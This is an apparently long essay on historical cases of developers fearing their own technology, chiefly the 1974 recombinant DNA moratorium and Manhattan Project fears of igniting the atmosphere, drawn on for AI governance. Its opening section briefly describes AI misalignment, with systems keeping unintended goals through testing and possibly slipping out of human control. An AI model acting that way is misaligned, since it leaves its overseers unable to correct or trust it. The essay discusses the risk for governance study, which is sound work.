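# When developers feared their own technology: cases of restraint and acceleration, and what they imply for AI

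## What fear of one's own technology means, and the four main cases

Fear of one's own technology is the belief, among the people who build a technology, that what they are building may do grave harm. Physicists working on the first atomic bomb wondered in 1942 whether it could set fire to the air. Thirty years later molecular biologists asked whether bacteria carrying borrowed genes could spread cancer. In the 2010s virologists quarrelled over experiments that could make a flu virus spread more easily, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now think that their own systems could slip out of human control. Researchers at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that build such systems, wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that developers cannot wait to observe the most severe harms before deciding how to prevent them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence,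 is a system that could match people at most intellectual work.)

Some developers who feared their own technology stopped, some continued after calculating the risk, and some built faster. Such developers are well placed to slow down, since they usually see the danger before anyone else does and can often stop without asking permission. But they have also spent years on the work, their careers and sometimes their fortunes depend on it, and many suspect that someone less careful will finish it if they don't.

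### Three fears

Developers who say they are afraid can mean different things. Fear of an accident is fear that the technology will do harm nobody wanted, as when a germ escapes or a bomb behaves in a way its designers did not foresee. Fear of misuse is fear that the technology will work as designed in the wrong hands. Fear of a rival is fear that an opponent will get the technology first. This last fear is not, strictly, a fear of one's own technology, but the same people often feel it at the same time, and it tends to make them speed up rather than hold back.

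The atomic bomb is the plainest example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to take nuclear weapons seriously. As *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) recounts, the "Einstein letters" stressed that the physicist Carl von Weizsäcker, who would know such a weapon was possible, had close ties to the German government. This fear of a rival helped to start the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the bomb. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, later recalled weighing that reason to hurry against the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

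Fear of misuse, by contrast, can lead builders to keep a technology secret, to abandon it, or to build it quickly so that they have a defence ready. They may also leave misuse out of the discussion. In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to handle the new genetics. *The Asilomar Conference* (Katja Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, found that the organisers deliberately left military uses off the agenda. Any restraint that came out of the conference was a response to the fear of accidents.

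The list for AI is similar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's governance researchers, names misuse by malicious actors, instability and war between states, and human extinction caused by misaligned AI. Misalignment, which is an accident in the terms used above, means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers do not write the system's behaviour line by line. They train it on large amounts of data and then test what it does, and a goal they never meant to instil can survive the testing.

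### What counts as restraint

Restraint means stopping, delaying, narrowing or giving up work that could have continued, at some sacrifice to those who do so. An engineer who drops a design because it cannot work is not showing restraint, and neither is a company that cancels a product nobody would buy, since it sacrifices little. Acceleration means starting, expanding or speeding up work because of a fear.

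Other writers define restraint more narrowly. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas reserves the word for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely. That would exclude the best-known example, the biologists' moratorium of 1974, which lasted months. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, counts only cases in which concern about harm overcame a real incentive and the harm would not soon have fallen on the person deciding. A scientist who stops because she might infect herself would not qualify. The looser definition is better for a question about developers, because laboratory workers are often the first people in danger. But it covers both a pause of a few months and a permanent promise, so it needs to distinguish degrees of restraint.

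The mildest form of restraint is a delay, such as a moratorium, which is an agreed halt to a specific kind of work, usually for a limited time. Vermeer's RAND Corporation study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), distinguishes moratoria from bans, which people presume to be permanent. It sorts moratoria by whether a legislature, another arm of government, or the scientists themselves impose them.

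Next, developers may narrow the work, continuing it under conditions or without its most dangerous part. For example, according to Grace, the Asilomar guidelines matched precautions to the apparent risk of each kind of experiment and advised against a small class of experiments altogether.

The strongest form of restraint is giving up a technology permanently. Vermeer cites South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear arsenal, though a state may give up a weapon for many reasons besides fear of it.

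### The four cases and the science behind them

| Case | Who feared what | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists feared that altered bacteria could spread disease | 1971–75 | A voluntary moratorium, then safety guidelines |
| Igniting the atmosphere | Manhattan Project physicists feared that a bomb could start a runaway reaction in the air | 1942–46 | Calculations; the bomb test went ahead |
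| Soviet biological weapons | Soviet officials and scientists feared that the United States was secretly ahead | From 1972 | A larger secret programme, in breach of a treaty |
| Gain-of-function research | Scientists and officials feared the escape or misuse of strengthened viruses | 2011–17 | A pause by researchers, then a pause in US government funding |

The Soviet entry is the weakest fit for "fear of one's own technology", because the fear that mattered most there was of a rival. It belongs in the table as the strongest example of fear making a weapons programme grow.

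The second case involves two nuclear reactions, fission and fusion. In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Chemists in Berlin saw the first sign of it in December 1938. Before autumn 1939, scientists in at least five countries had recognised that it might make a weapon, as Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser recount in *We've Been Here Before*, an essay on historical precedents for governing AI. In fusion, very hot, light nuclei collide and join, which releases energy. The first atomic bombs worked by fission. The worry, which the historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his blog Restricted Data, was that a fission bomb's heat might make nuclei in the surrounding air fuse, and that each round of fusion might release enough energy to start the next.

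Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, which biologists first did in the early 1970s. A bacterium given this DNA can copy it each time it divides, and may make whatever the added gene codes for. The technique promised cheap medicines, but it also raised the possibility of a common gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus.

Gain-of-function research is any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine and harmless, but people disagree about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread between mammals. Supporters hope to learn which natural strains to monitor, while critics answer that the experiments may themselves create a dangerous strain.

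The treaty in the Soviet case is the Biological Weapons Convention. States signed it in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but permits work for protective and peaceful purposes. It set up no system of verification, meaning a way for one party to check that another is keeping a promise to stop. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts gives Soviet biological weapons research as its best example of work that governments will do despite strong social norms against it when they think they can hide it.

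A treaty without verification leaves each side guessing at the other's intentions. This uncertainty is central to what political scientists call the security dilemma. Each government sees only what the other does, and a precaution often looks the same as preparation for attack. When one side arms or hides its work to feel safer, the other sees a threat and responds in kind. Both end up in more danger than before, though neither may have wanted the contest.

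Restraint can set this off too. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared what fission could do, pressed his colleagues to hold back their results. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, Igor Kurchatov and his fellow physicists in Leningrad noticed that papers on fission had thinned out in the leading American journal. They took this as proof of their suspicion that a weapons project was under way, and pressed Soviet officials harder to take the matter seriously.

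### How to tell whether fear was the cause

Fear that came before a decision may not have caused it. People who stop or speed up work on a technology usually have several reasons, and they may be open about only some of them. Four checks help establish whether fear was a cause, and the recombinant DNA moratorium shows how they work.

The fear should be on record before the decision, because anyone can later remember having had doubts. For recombinant DNA, the record is good. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Robert Pollack and Matthew Cobb, 2022) describes how Pollack, while teaching a summer course in June 1971, heard of a plan in Paul Berg's Stanford laboratory to put DNA from a tumour virus into gut bacteria. He and a colleague drafted a letter to two scientific journals about such dangers but never sent it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial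 Fate*, by the historian Doogab Yi (2025), also dates the alarm to that summer, three years before the moratorium.

For a decision to count as a case of fear, the people who made it should have cited the danger at the time. The letter of July 1974, excerpted in David Baltimore's *Session I Keynote* (2022), asked scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments "until the potential hazards of such recombinant DNA molecules have been better evaluated" or until there were adequate ways to contain them. But a danger that people cite may not be what motivated them. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power often invoke the Fukushima accident, which may have formed their view or may be the most memorable argument for a view they already held. AI Impacts could not say how much each explanation contributes.

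The people who decided on the change should have given something up to make it, as scientists did in 1974 when, as Grace notes, they had important experiments on hold. This test is much weaker for acceleration, because a general or laboratory director who warns of a rival and asks for a bigger budget gains by being believed. In those cases, private papers and secret spending are better evidence than speeches.

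The last check, and the hardest to pass, is that no other motive should explain the change equally well. Grace found that the biologists also wanted to keep the government from regulating them, and Yi shows that Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. Hope of profit was a reason to resume the work, so it cannot account for the halt, but a wish to head off regulation could account for part of it.

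Some supposed cases of restraint are much less convincing. Maas lists the decline of electric cars in the early 1900s among his examples of delay and says it happened because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Weak batteries would explain it at least as well. Maas also warns of the opposite mistake, assuming that an abandoned technology could never have worked when people gave it up because of the risk.

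These cases concern what people believed, and a fear can change history even if it is mistaken. Grace judges that the hazards that worried the biologists turned out to be almost non-existent. She adds that those who urged caution need not have thought disaster likely, because a small chance of a very large harm can justify a pause.

### Why famous cases mislead

Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that people thinking about new technologies rely too often on one episode, usually the Manhattan Project or Asilomar. The familiar examples are also skewed. Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control, while projects that were proposed but never built end up in footnotes. His essay covers atomic aircraft, radiological weapons and dozens of nuclear weapons programmes that states cancelled, and his longlist has about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.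 On that evidence, restraint is more common than people think.

Scientists seem to rarely call for moratoria on their own work. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015) looks for occasions when researchers asked for a halt to their own work pending a meeting, and counts "at least two", with several other contenders. In the cases AI Impacts examined closely of valuable technologies that people had held back, the resistance came largely from people other than the developers. Climate scientists and campaigners opposed geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the planet), local protesters opposed nuclear power, and ethics boards kept researchers from deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines.

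Some acceleration is also missing from the public record, because a state that breaks a treaty tries to hide it. If the first bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be here to list the case, so historians can only study fears of that size that did not come true. These distortions bias the record in different directions, and there is no good way to correct for their combined effect, so a count of cases will not show how likely frightened builders are to stop. The cases are more useful for comparing the conditions under which builders did and did not stop.

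### Four views and the points on which they part

Each of the four cases is the best evidence for a different view. The recombinant DNA moratorium supports the view that fear can make developers stop. A more sceptical view is that developers calculate the danger, find it small enough, and go on, as the physicists did when they considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The Soviet programme can be used to argue that fear speeds developers up, because a frightened state suspects its rivals of working in secret. The history of gain-of-function research suggests that restraint depends less on developers' own feelings than on the decisions of funders and governments.

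Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone stops when a rival may not, whether the danger can be measured, whether it would fall on the builders themselves or on strangers, and how much the builders give up by stopping.

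## The case that fear can make developers stop: the recombinant DNA moratorium

People who think fear can make developers stop usually begin with 1974, when molecular biologists voluntarily put off some of the most promising experiments in their field because they worried about the results. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the appeal for the pause, said in 1977 that it had been right "in that time and place", though he would not say whether he would do it again. Grace concluded only that informal social mechanisms "can work well to do some things, in at least one ...". Maas draws a broader lesson, that the record of abandoned and delayed technologies should make people somewhat less pessimistic about restraint in general.

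### One postponed experiment

Berg wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Some batches of early polio vaccine had contained SV40 because manufacturers grew the vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and a survey in 1961–62 found antibodies to the virus in many vaccinated people. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, wondered whether bacteria could copy the SV40 DNA. To find out, she would have to put it into the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

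After Mertz described the plan at Robert Pollack's summer course in June 1971, Pollack telephoned Berg to object. The fullest account of what followed is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, in the later years of the controversy. According to Fredrickson, Berg canvassed other scientists, some of whom told him there was a line in altering genes that nobody should cross until more was known. That autumn he told his co-workers to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. One of them left for Michigan in the spring, and the postponement became indefinite.

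Berg continued the rest of the project. In 1972 he and his colleagues joined bacterial DNA to SV40 DNA, making the first man-made hybrid, but they did not put it into bacteria. He also asked Pollack to help organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, which took place in January 1973 at Asilomar, two years before the famous conference there. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no known virus that had caused cancer in people. They also argued about money and how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths in the search for a cancer cure might be acceptable given the lives saved. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the work.

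### From a private decision to a public appeal

Berg's method of joining DNA was laborious, and few laboratories could have copied it. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much easier one. Berg said it "made it possible for anybody to do anything", as quoted in *An Absolute Good?*, a 2025 history of the affair in Distillations magazine.

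Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the dangers. On the last morning, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to study them, and to make the request public. Singer and Söll drafted a letter warning of new hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", which *Science* printed in September.

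The Academy gave the job to Berg, who was already alarmed. Scientists were telephoning him for materials, and when he asked whether they had thought about the risks of their planned experiments, he found that they hadn't. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some people who requested the new plasmids wanted to do the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled. Anyone less worried than he was could still do the experiment, and the new method had greatly increased the number of people able to do it.

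In April 1974 Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. The group decided to follow his suggestion.

### What the scientists agreed to defer

Eleven people signed the resulting letter, among them Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the easier method, and Watson. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

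- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. (A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies and can pass to other bacteria.) The type also covered certain new combinations of resistance.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

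They advised colleagues to weigh carefully any experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, since many animal cells contain stretches of DNA that also occur in tumour viruses, but they did not ask for a halt to this work. They asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen. Fear led them to write the list, but Grace found that they kept it short partly to improve the chance that other scientists would accept it.

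### How far the halt held

Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and Grace reached the same conclusion. No authority enforced it. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had signed the letter, set aside polio studies that used the new technique. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent the signatories a 16-page reply and hundreds of copies to other biologists. He endorsed the letter's aims, argued for tightening some of the restrictions, and pledged to stop the type 1 experiments he already had under way.

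*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) draws on European archives to show that the letter met both agreement and suspicion in Europe. Scientists at a workshop in Ghent heard its contents in May 1974, before publication, and generally approved. By the end of July, Britain had set up a committee of experts under Eric Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge. But Charles Weissmann, who ran a molecular biology institute in Zürich, later reported hearing a colleague complain that the Americans were running a "closed shop". The colleague said they had taken the first interesting results and would probably go on exploring them while urging everyone else to wait. Weissmann himself worried that Europe would fall behind, and he pressed for a high-security laboratory where Europeans could do the deferred work.

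As far as is known, nobody acted on these suspicions by breaking the moratorium, probably in part because molecular biologists made their careers by publishing. A result from a deferred experiment would have been hard to use without admitting how it was obtained, so openness discouraged violations, somewhat as inspections do under a treaty. It could not restrain a secret military laboratory, and Soviet officials were enlarging a weapons programme in those same years. The halt also covered only a small part of biology for about seven months, with a meeting already promised at the end, and scientists may accept a delay of that length when they would not accept an open-ended one.

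### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 scientists attended the Asilomar conference of 24–27 February 1975. About 60 came from outside the United States, including five from the Soviet Union. Berg chose the guest list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended. The organisers kept human genetic engineering and weapons off the agenda, but one working group still warned against military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them.

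Nobody knew how the meeting was meant to reach a decision. Baltimore told the opening session that if its members could not agree, there was no one else to turn to. On the second day, a panel on plasmids presented a long, cautious set of rules, and Watson called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions. Singer immediately asked what had changed in the past six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone in the room believed the work carried no hazard at all.

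The panel on animal viruses was much less strict and thought existing rules for tumour viruses were adequate for most experiments. Andrew Lewis of the NIH was alone in writing a minority report, which argued that nobody should put animal-virus DNA into such hybrids until safer carriers existed. A day later the panel issued a new report that endorsed both secure laboratories and safer organisms, and every signatory agreed.

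Three lawyers spoke on the third evening. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their work against its benefits, because that was a decision for society. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence and strict liability, and mentioned in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their laboratories. Berg later said that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience".

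By morning, Fredrickson writes, this had made the scientists more determined to close ranks and show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers had stayed up most of the night drafting a statement. At the last session Brenner forced a vote on whether to end the pause and proceed with safeguards, and the proposal passed overwhelmingly. When Berg put the whole statement to the room shortly before noon, four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he could not support wording he had not seen.

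### Matching the precaution to the risk

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that scientists plan containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It defined four levels of containment.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
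| Minimal | Hazards well understood and slight | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism, probably no more harmful than the old | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that throws up droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of making something harmful | Gloves, lower air pressure inside than out, weakened host organisms |
| High | Possible severe harm to staff or public | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, hosts tested for inability to spread |

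Berg and colleagues called these assignments provisional and expected to move experiments up or down as evidence came in. They also kept part of the moratorium in force. For the time being, researchers were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow large volumes of organisms that could make harmful products.

Weakened host bacteria, an idea that Brenner championed at the meeting, were one of the main safeguards. Air locks and gloves can fail through carelessness, but a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory ought to be safe even if it escapes. The organisers thought that such strains could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". Grace reports that the strains were hardier than their makers believed, so this safeguard would have been weaker than planned if the hazards had been as bad as some people feared.

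The new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. Scientists had to follow them to receive NIH money, which funded most researchers in the field. The rules did not bind companies, but companies followed them anyway, and Grace thinks they did so more rigorously than most universities.

### Cambridge, Congress and the retreat

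By then the debate had spread beyond scientists. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, and Al Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who enjoyed fighting with the university, asked whether its scientists were about to create a monster. The city council held a crowded hearing that ran until one in the morning. Two weeks later it voted to impose its own three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

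The board spent months on the question, visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT, and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On its advice, Cambridge became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA, which in effect made the NIH guidelines binding within the city. Many scientists had dreaded this sort of public involvement, but the outsiders on the board reached conclusions close to the experts'.

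Congress was harder to satisfy, and by 1978 its members had introduced 16 bills. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, proposed a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Berg spent much of his time opposing such measures. "For me and many of my colleagues," he wrote to a senator, the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". The bills failed after more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm, scientists had lobbied hard, and Kennedy had withdrawn support from his own bill.

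The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and the next year it made the guidelines voluntary. New evidence, including experiments designed to test the hazard, drove much of this, but competition also played a part. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization, a private association of leading scientists, pressed the Americans to loosen their rules and opposed stricter ones in Europe because they would put European biologists at a disadvantage. In December 1977 the committee's secretary told an NIH hearing that Europeans were already doing studies that American rules still held up. Fear of falling behind had not broken the moratorium in 1974, but within three years it was helping to loosen the rules that replaced it.

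### Was fear the cause?

The best evidence that fear made developers stop is Berg's private decision in 1971 to postpone his experiment, before there was any public controversy or legislative interest. He did so even though it was a good experiment, rival laboratories were working on related problems and, according to Distillations, Pollack's call had annoyed him.

However, self-examination was not enough. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack said that he would probably have explained his worries away if his own work had been at stake, comparing the effect to a shade coming down over the eyes. A colleague whose own work was not at stake had to raise the alarm, which spread once less skilled people could use the technique. The fear that led to the letter was therefore largely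 about what other laboratories would do with a shared technology. Since every laboratory could worry about the others, a general halt was easier to agree on than one aimed at particular laboratories.

Biologists certainly also wanted to keep the government out. *Trust in Science*, an article about later calls to ban the editing of human embryos, quotes Berg as recalling that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". But if they had mainly wanted to avoid notice in 1974, they could have stayed quiet. Instead, they published in leading journals and held a press conference. This doesn't settle the matter, since candour can also be a way to earn trust, and Berg later thought that it had been. Still, the warnings about danger came first, and the lawyers did not speak until seven months into the halt. Fear of harm seems to better explain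 why biologists stopped, while fear of regulators and lawsuits explains a good deal about how they started again, particularly why they were so keen to leave Asilomar with an agreement.

The political climate also added to biologists' worry. Mertz, who had recently been a student at MIT during the Vietnam War protests, said she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people". Baltimore has also linked his concern about biohazards to the politics of the day. The atomic bomb was a recent memory, and many young biologists already believed that scientists were responsible for what they made.

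### What the critics say

During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter, signed by several geneticists, which argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate their own field alone. The letter called for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the participants assessed only the experiments they wanted to do, and so ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. He also suggested that the organisers refused to publish one panel's dissent at length because visible disagreement might have invited outsiders to take control.

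Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting worked because its agenda was narrow. They think scientists can settle a technical question about containment in four days, but a dispute over values, such as the one about stem cells, needs a different kind of forum. Berg also thinks the journalists kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting that handed down rules. *Pathogen Security* makes a related case for self-regulation, arguing that guidelines are easy to revise as knowledge changes and that the scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting early. The second claim is only half convincing, because the scientists' openness had helped bring on the bills they then had to defeat.

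The narrow agenda seems justified as a way to reach agreement on laboratory safety, but it is much harder to defend as a way to decide whether a technology should exist. The participants wanted to resume their work, and many took it for granted that science should continue. Grace thinks it far from obvious that they would have shut down a large part of the field if the danger had looked serious but remained unproven. Asilomar shows that scientists can accept a delay and a set of rules, but the scientists there were never asked to give up the technology.

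Watson, by contrast, complained that there had been too much caution. He had signed the letter and soon called himself a "jackass" for doing so. By 1977 he thought the affair "hopelessly overblown", and he described the moratorium as "a silly emotional response" of which scientists should be ashamed. None of the feared organisms appeared, which seemed to support him. But nobody had that evidence in 1974, and Fredrickson argues that it should not count in judging what people did then. Singer's question to Watson at Asilomar is still the right one to ask, because he had changed his mind within a few months and could point to no new data on the hazard. In 2025 Baltimore still held that things "would have been a lot worse" if they had not acted, though he may have meant the politics as much as the biology.

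Watson's scorn does point to a burden that outlasted the moratorium. The people who raised the alarm spent years before committees defending the work they had been the first to question. Berg could resume his experiments in 1975 but could not recover the time he spent this way. A developer who saw what happened to him might well keep a worry private.

### How far one case can stretch

Hank Greely, writing for Stanford Law School in 2015, thought that scientists had called too few moratoriums like the one in 1974 for anyone to say whether they work. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, compared the Asilomar conference with the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later, and noted that individual scientists organised the conference while states organised the convention. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University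 who was preparing a summit at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, wanted people to remember how uncertain the moment was, when well-trained scientists disagreed and kept changing their minds.

Maas collects many cases to avoid relying on a single one. His candidates include the Tokugawa shoguns' ban on firearms in Japan, which lasted about 250 years, a Soviet plan for an early form of internet, and Edward Teller's design for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built Teller's bomb, and the Soviet leadership cancelled the network.

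One objection is that many of these technologies were expensive, worked badly or lost to something better, in which case nobody restrained anything. Maas partly accepts this. In some cases, he grants, people gave up because they thought a technology would fail or cost too much, and he attributes others to political instability, rivalry between institutions or diplomatic bargaining. He finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public opinion in only a few. But he argues that the overall record is still better than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests, and that people at the time often thought these technologies inevitable. He is also right that motives can be mixed. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were abandoned because of both safety worries and cost, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

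Maas's examples are a fair reply to anyone who claims that every useful technology gets built. They give much less support to the claim that fear makes developers stop, since governments made the decision in most of them, often for reasons unrelated to fear. The biologists of 1974 remain the clearest case of developers who stopped themselves. Stopping was easier for them because their field was small, it had few funders and little commercial money yet, and they expected the delay to be short.

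## The case that fear ends in a calculation: igniting the atmosphere

Some developers who fear a disaster work out whether it can happen, and go on if the answer satisfies them. People who think fear usually ends this way point to the Manhattan Project physicists, who asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They did not pause their work while they investigated. The biologists of 1974 had to wait for evidence because nobody could calculate how an altered bacterium would behave in a human gut, but the physicists had a theory of nuclear reactions, much of it borrowed from the study of stars, and used it to reach a first answer very quickly.

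### Teller's question

In 1941 Enrico Fermi, who would build the first nuclear reactor, suggested to Edward Teller that a fission explosion might be hot enough to make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse. Teller spent the next decade trying to build a bomb that worked this way. In July 1942 he joined a small group of theorists whom J. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a history of hydrogen fusion research, lists Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among those present.

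Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, told the story in a 1991 interview that Horgan printed word for word in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller came to the office one day and asked what a bomb would do to the air. The hope for a bigger weapon depended on igniting deuterium, and the same physics raised a fear for the planet. If a bomb could ignite deuterium, perhaps it could also make the nitrogen nuclei in the atmosphere fuse, which would release a great deal of energy. Bethe said this "caused great excitement".

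Oppenheimer travelled by train from Berkeley to Michigan to discuss the question with Arthur Compton, then his superior. (Other accounts put the trip in 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed, but Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, has him set out from Los Alamos in July 1943.) According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton recalled in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that the two men thought further experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not burn. Ball adds that the danger of a German bomb seemed to leave them no choice but to press on while the theorists tried to measure the risk.

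Bethe, meanwhile, looked at whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "incredibly unlikely". He also thought some of Teller's assumptions were unjustified. Teller soon agreed with him, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back, so the worst of the alarm seems to have lasted about as long as his trip. Bethe said in 1982 that he hadn't believed the idea "from the first minute" and would not have gone to Michigan over it.

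Bethe's later accounts differ on how certain that first result was. In the 1970s he wrote that ignition was "simply impossible" and had never been a matter of probabilities. In 1991 he said his own 1942 work had found it "unlikely", and that Konopinski's later, more careful work had found it "impossible". The 1991 version is probably closer to what the group knew in 1942. If so, the project first went ahead on a judgment that the end of the world was very improbable.

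### Before the test

Teller gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos. According to Bethe, Konopinski showed in detail why the atmosphere could not burn. Bethe thought this settled the question well before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945.

Most people remember the fear at Trinity through a joke Fermi made hours before the test, when he offered to take bets on whether it would destroy the world. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), an account of the test, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the talk had calmed people down. Groves's reason to consider a delay was the weather. Waiting for a storm to pass would have been safer, but more local people would have been awake to see a secret operation, and President Truman was about to start negotiating with Stalin at Potsdam. Bethe told Horgan that he never thought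 about igniting the atmosphere that morning. He was worried that the initiator, a component he had helped design, might not work.

Wiescher and Langanke point out that when the bomb went off, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Compton and Oppenheimer had thought in 1942 that experiments were necessary, but three years later the physicists still had only theory.

### The argument of LA-602

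Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the theory in a secret 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The report came a year after Trinity, so it cannot have reassured anyone before the test, though it probably contains much of what Konopinski had already worked out. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, an online essay, wrongly dates the report to six months before Trinity, which makes the checking look more orderly than it was.

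Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so two nitrogen nuclei will fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which in a gas requires a very high temperature. The reaction produces fragments that fly apart with up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. These fragments hit and heat other nuclei, which might cause more fusion. The nuclei also heat the electrons around them, and hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. The burning can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses as radiation.

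The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. They had no measurements, so they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were uncertain. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they touched and that each reaction released the full 17.7 MeV.

Even on these assumptions, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. But the margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and the safety factor fell to about 1.6 at a temperature a little above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. The paper called this narrowing "disquieting".

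They then asked whether a bomb could make air that hot. It would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because the fragments would escape from a smaller one before passing on their energy. That would take the complete fission of something like a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and they thought at most 1 per cent would. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

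A hydrogen bomb might waste less of its energy, so the authors also considered bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a large enough mass of hot air, the radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and take still more energy from them, a process called Compton scattering. This would keep the reaction from spreading indefinitely, but the authors noted that a reaction confined to a few hundred metres might still be a worldwide catastrophe because of the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination.

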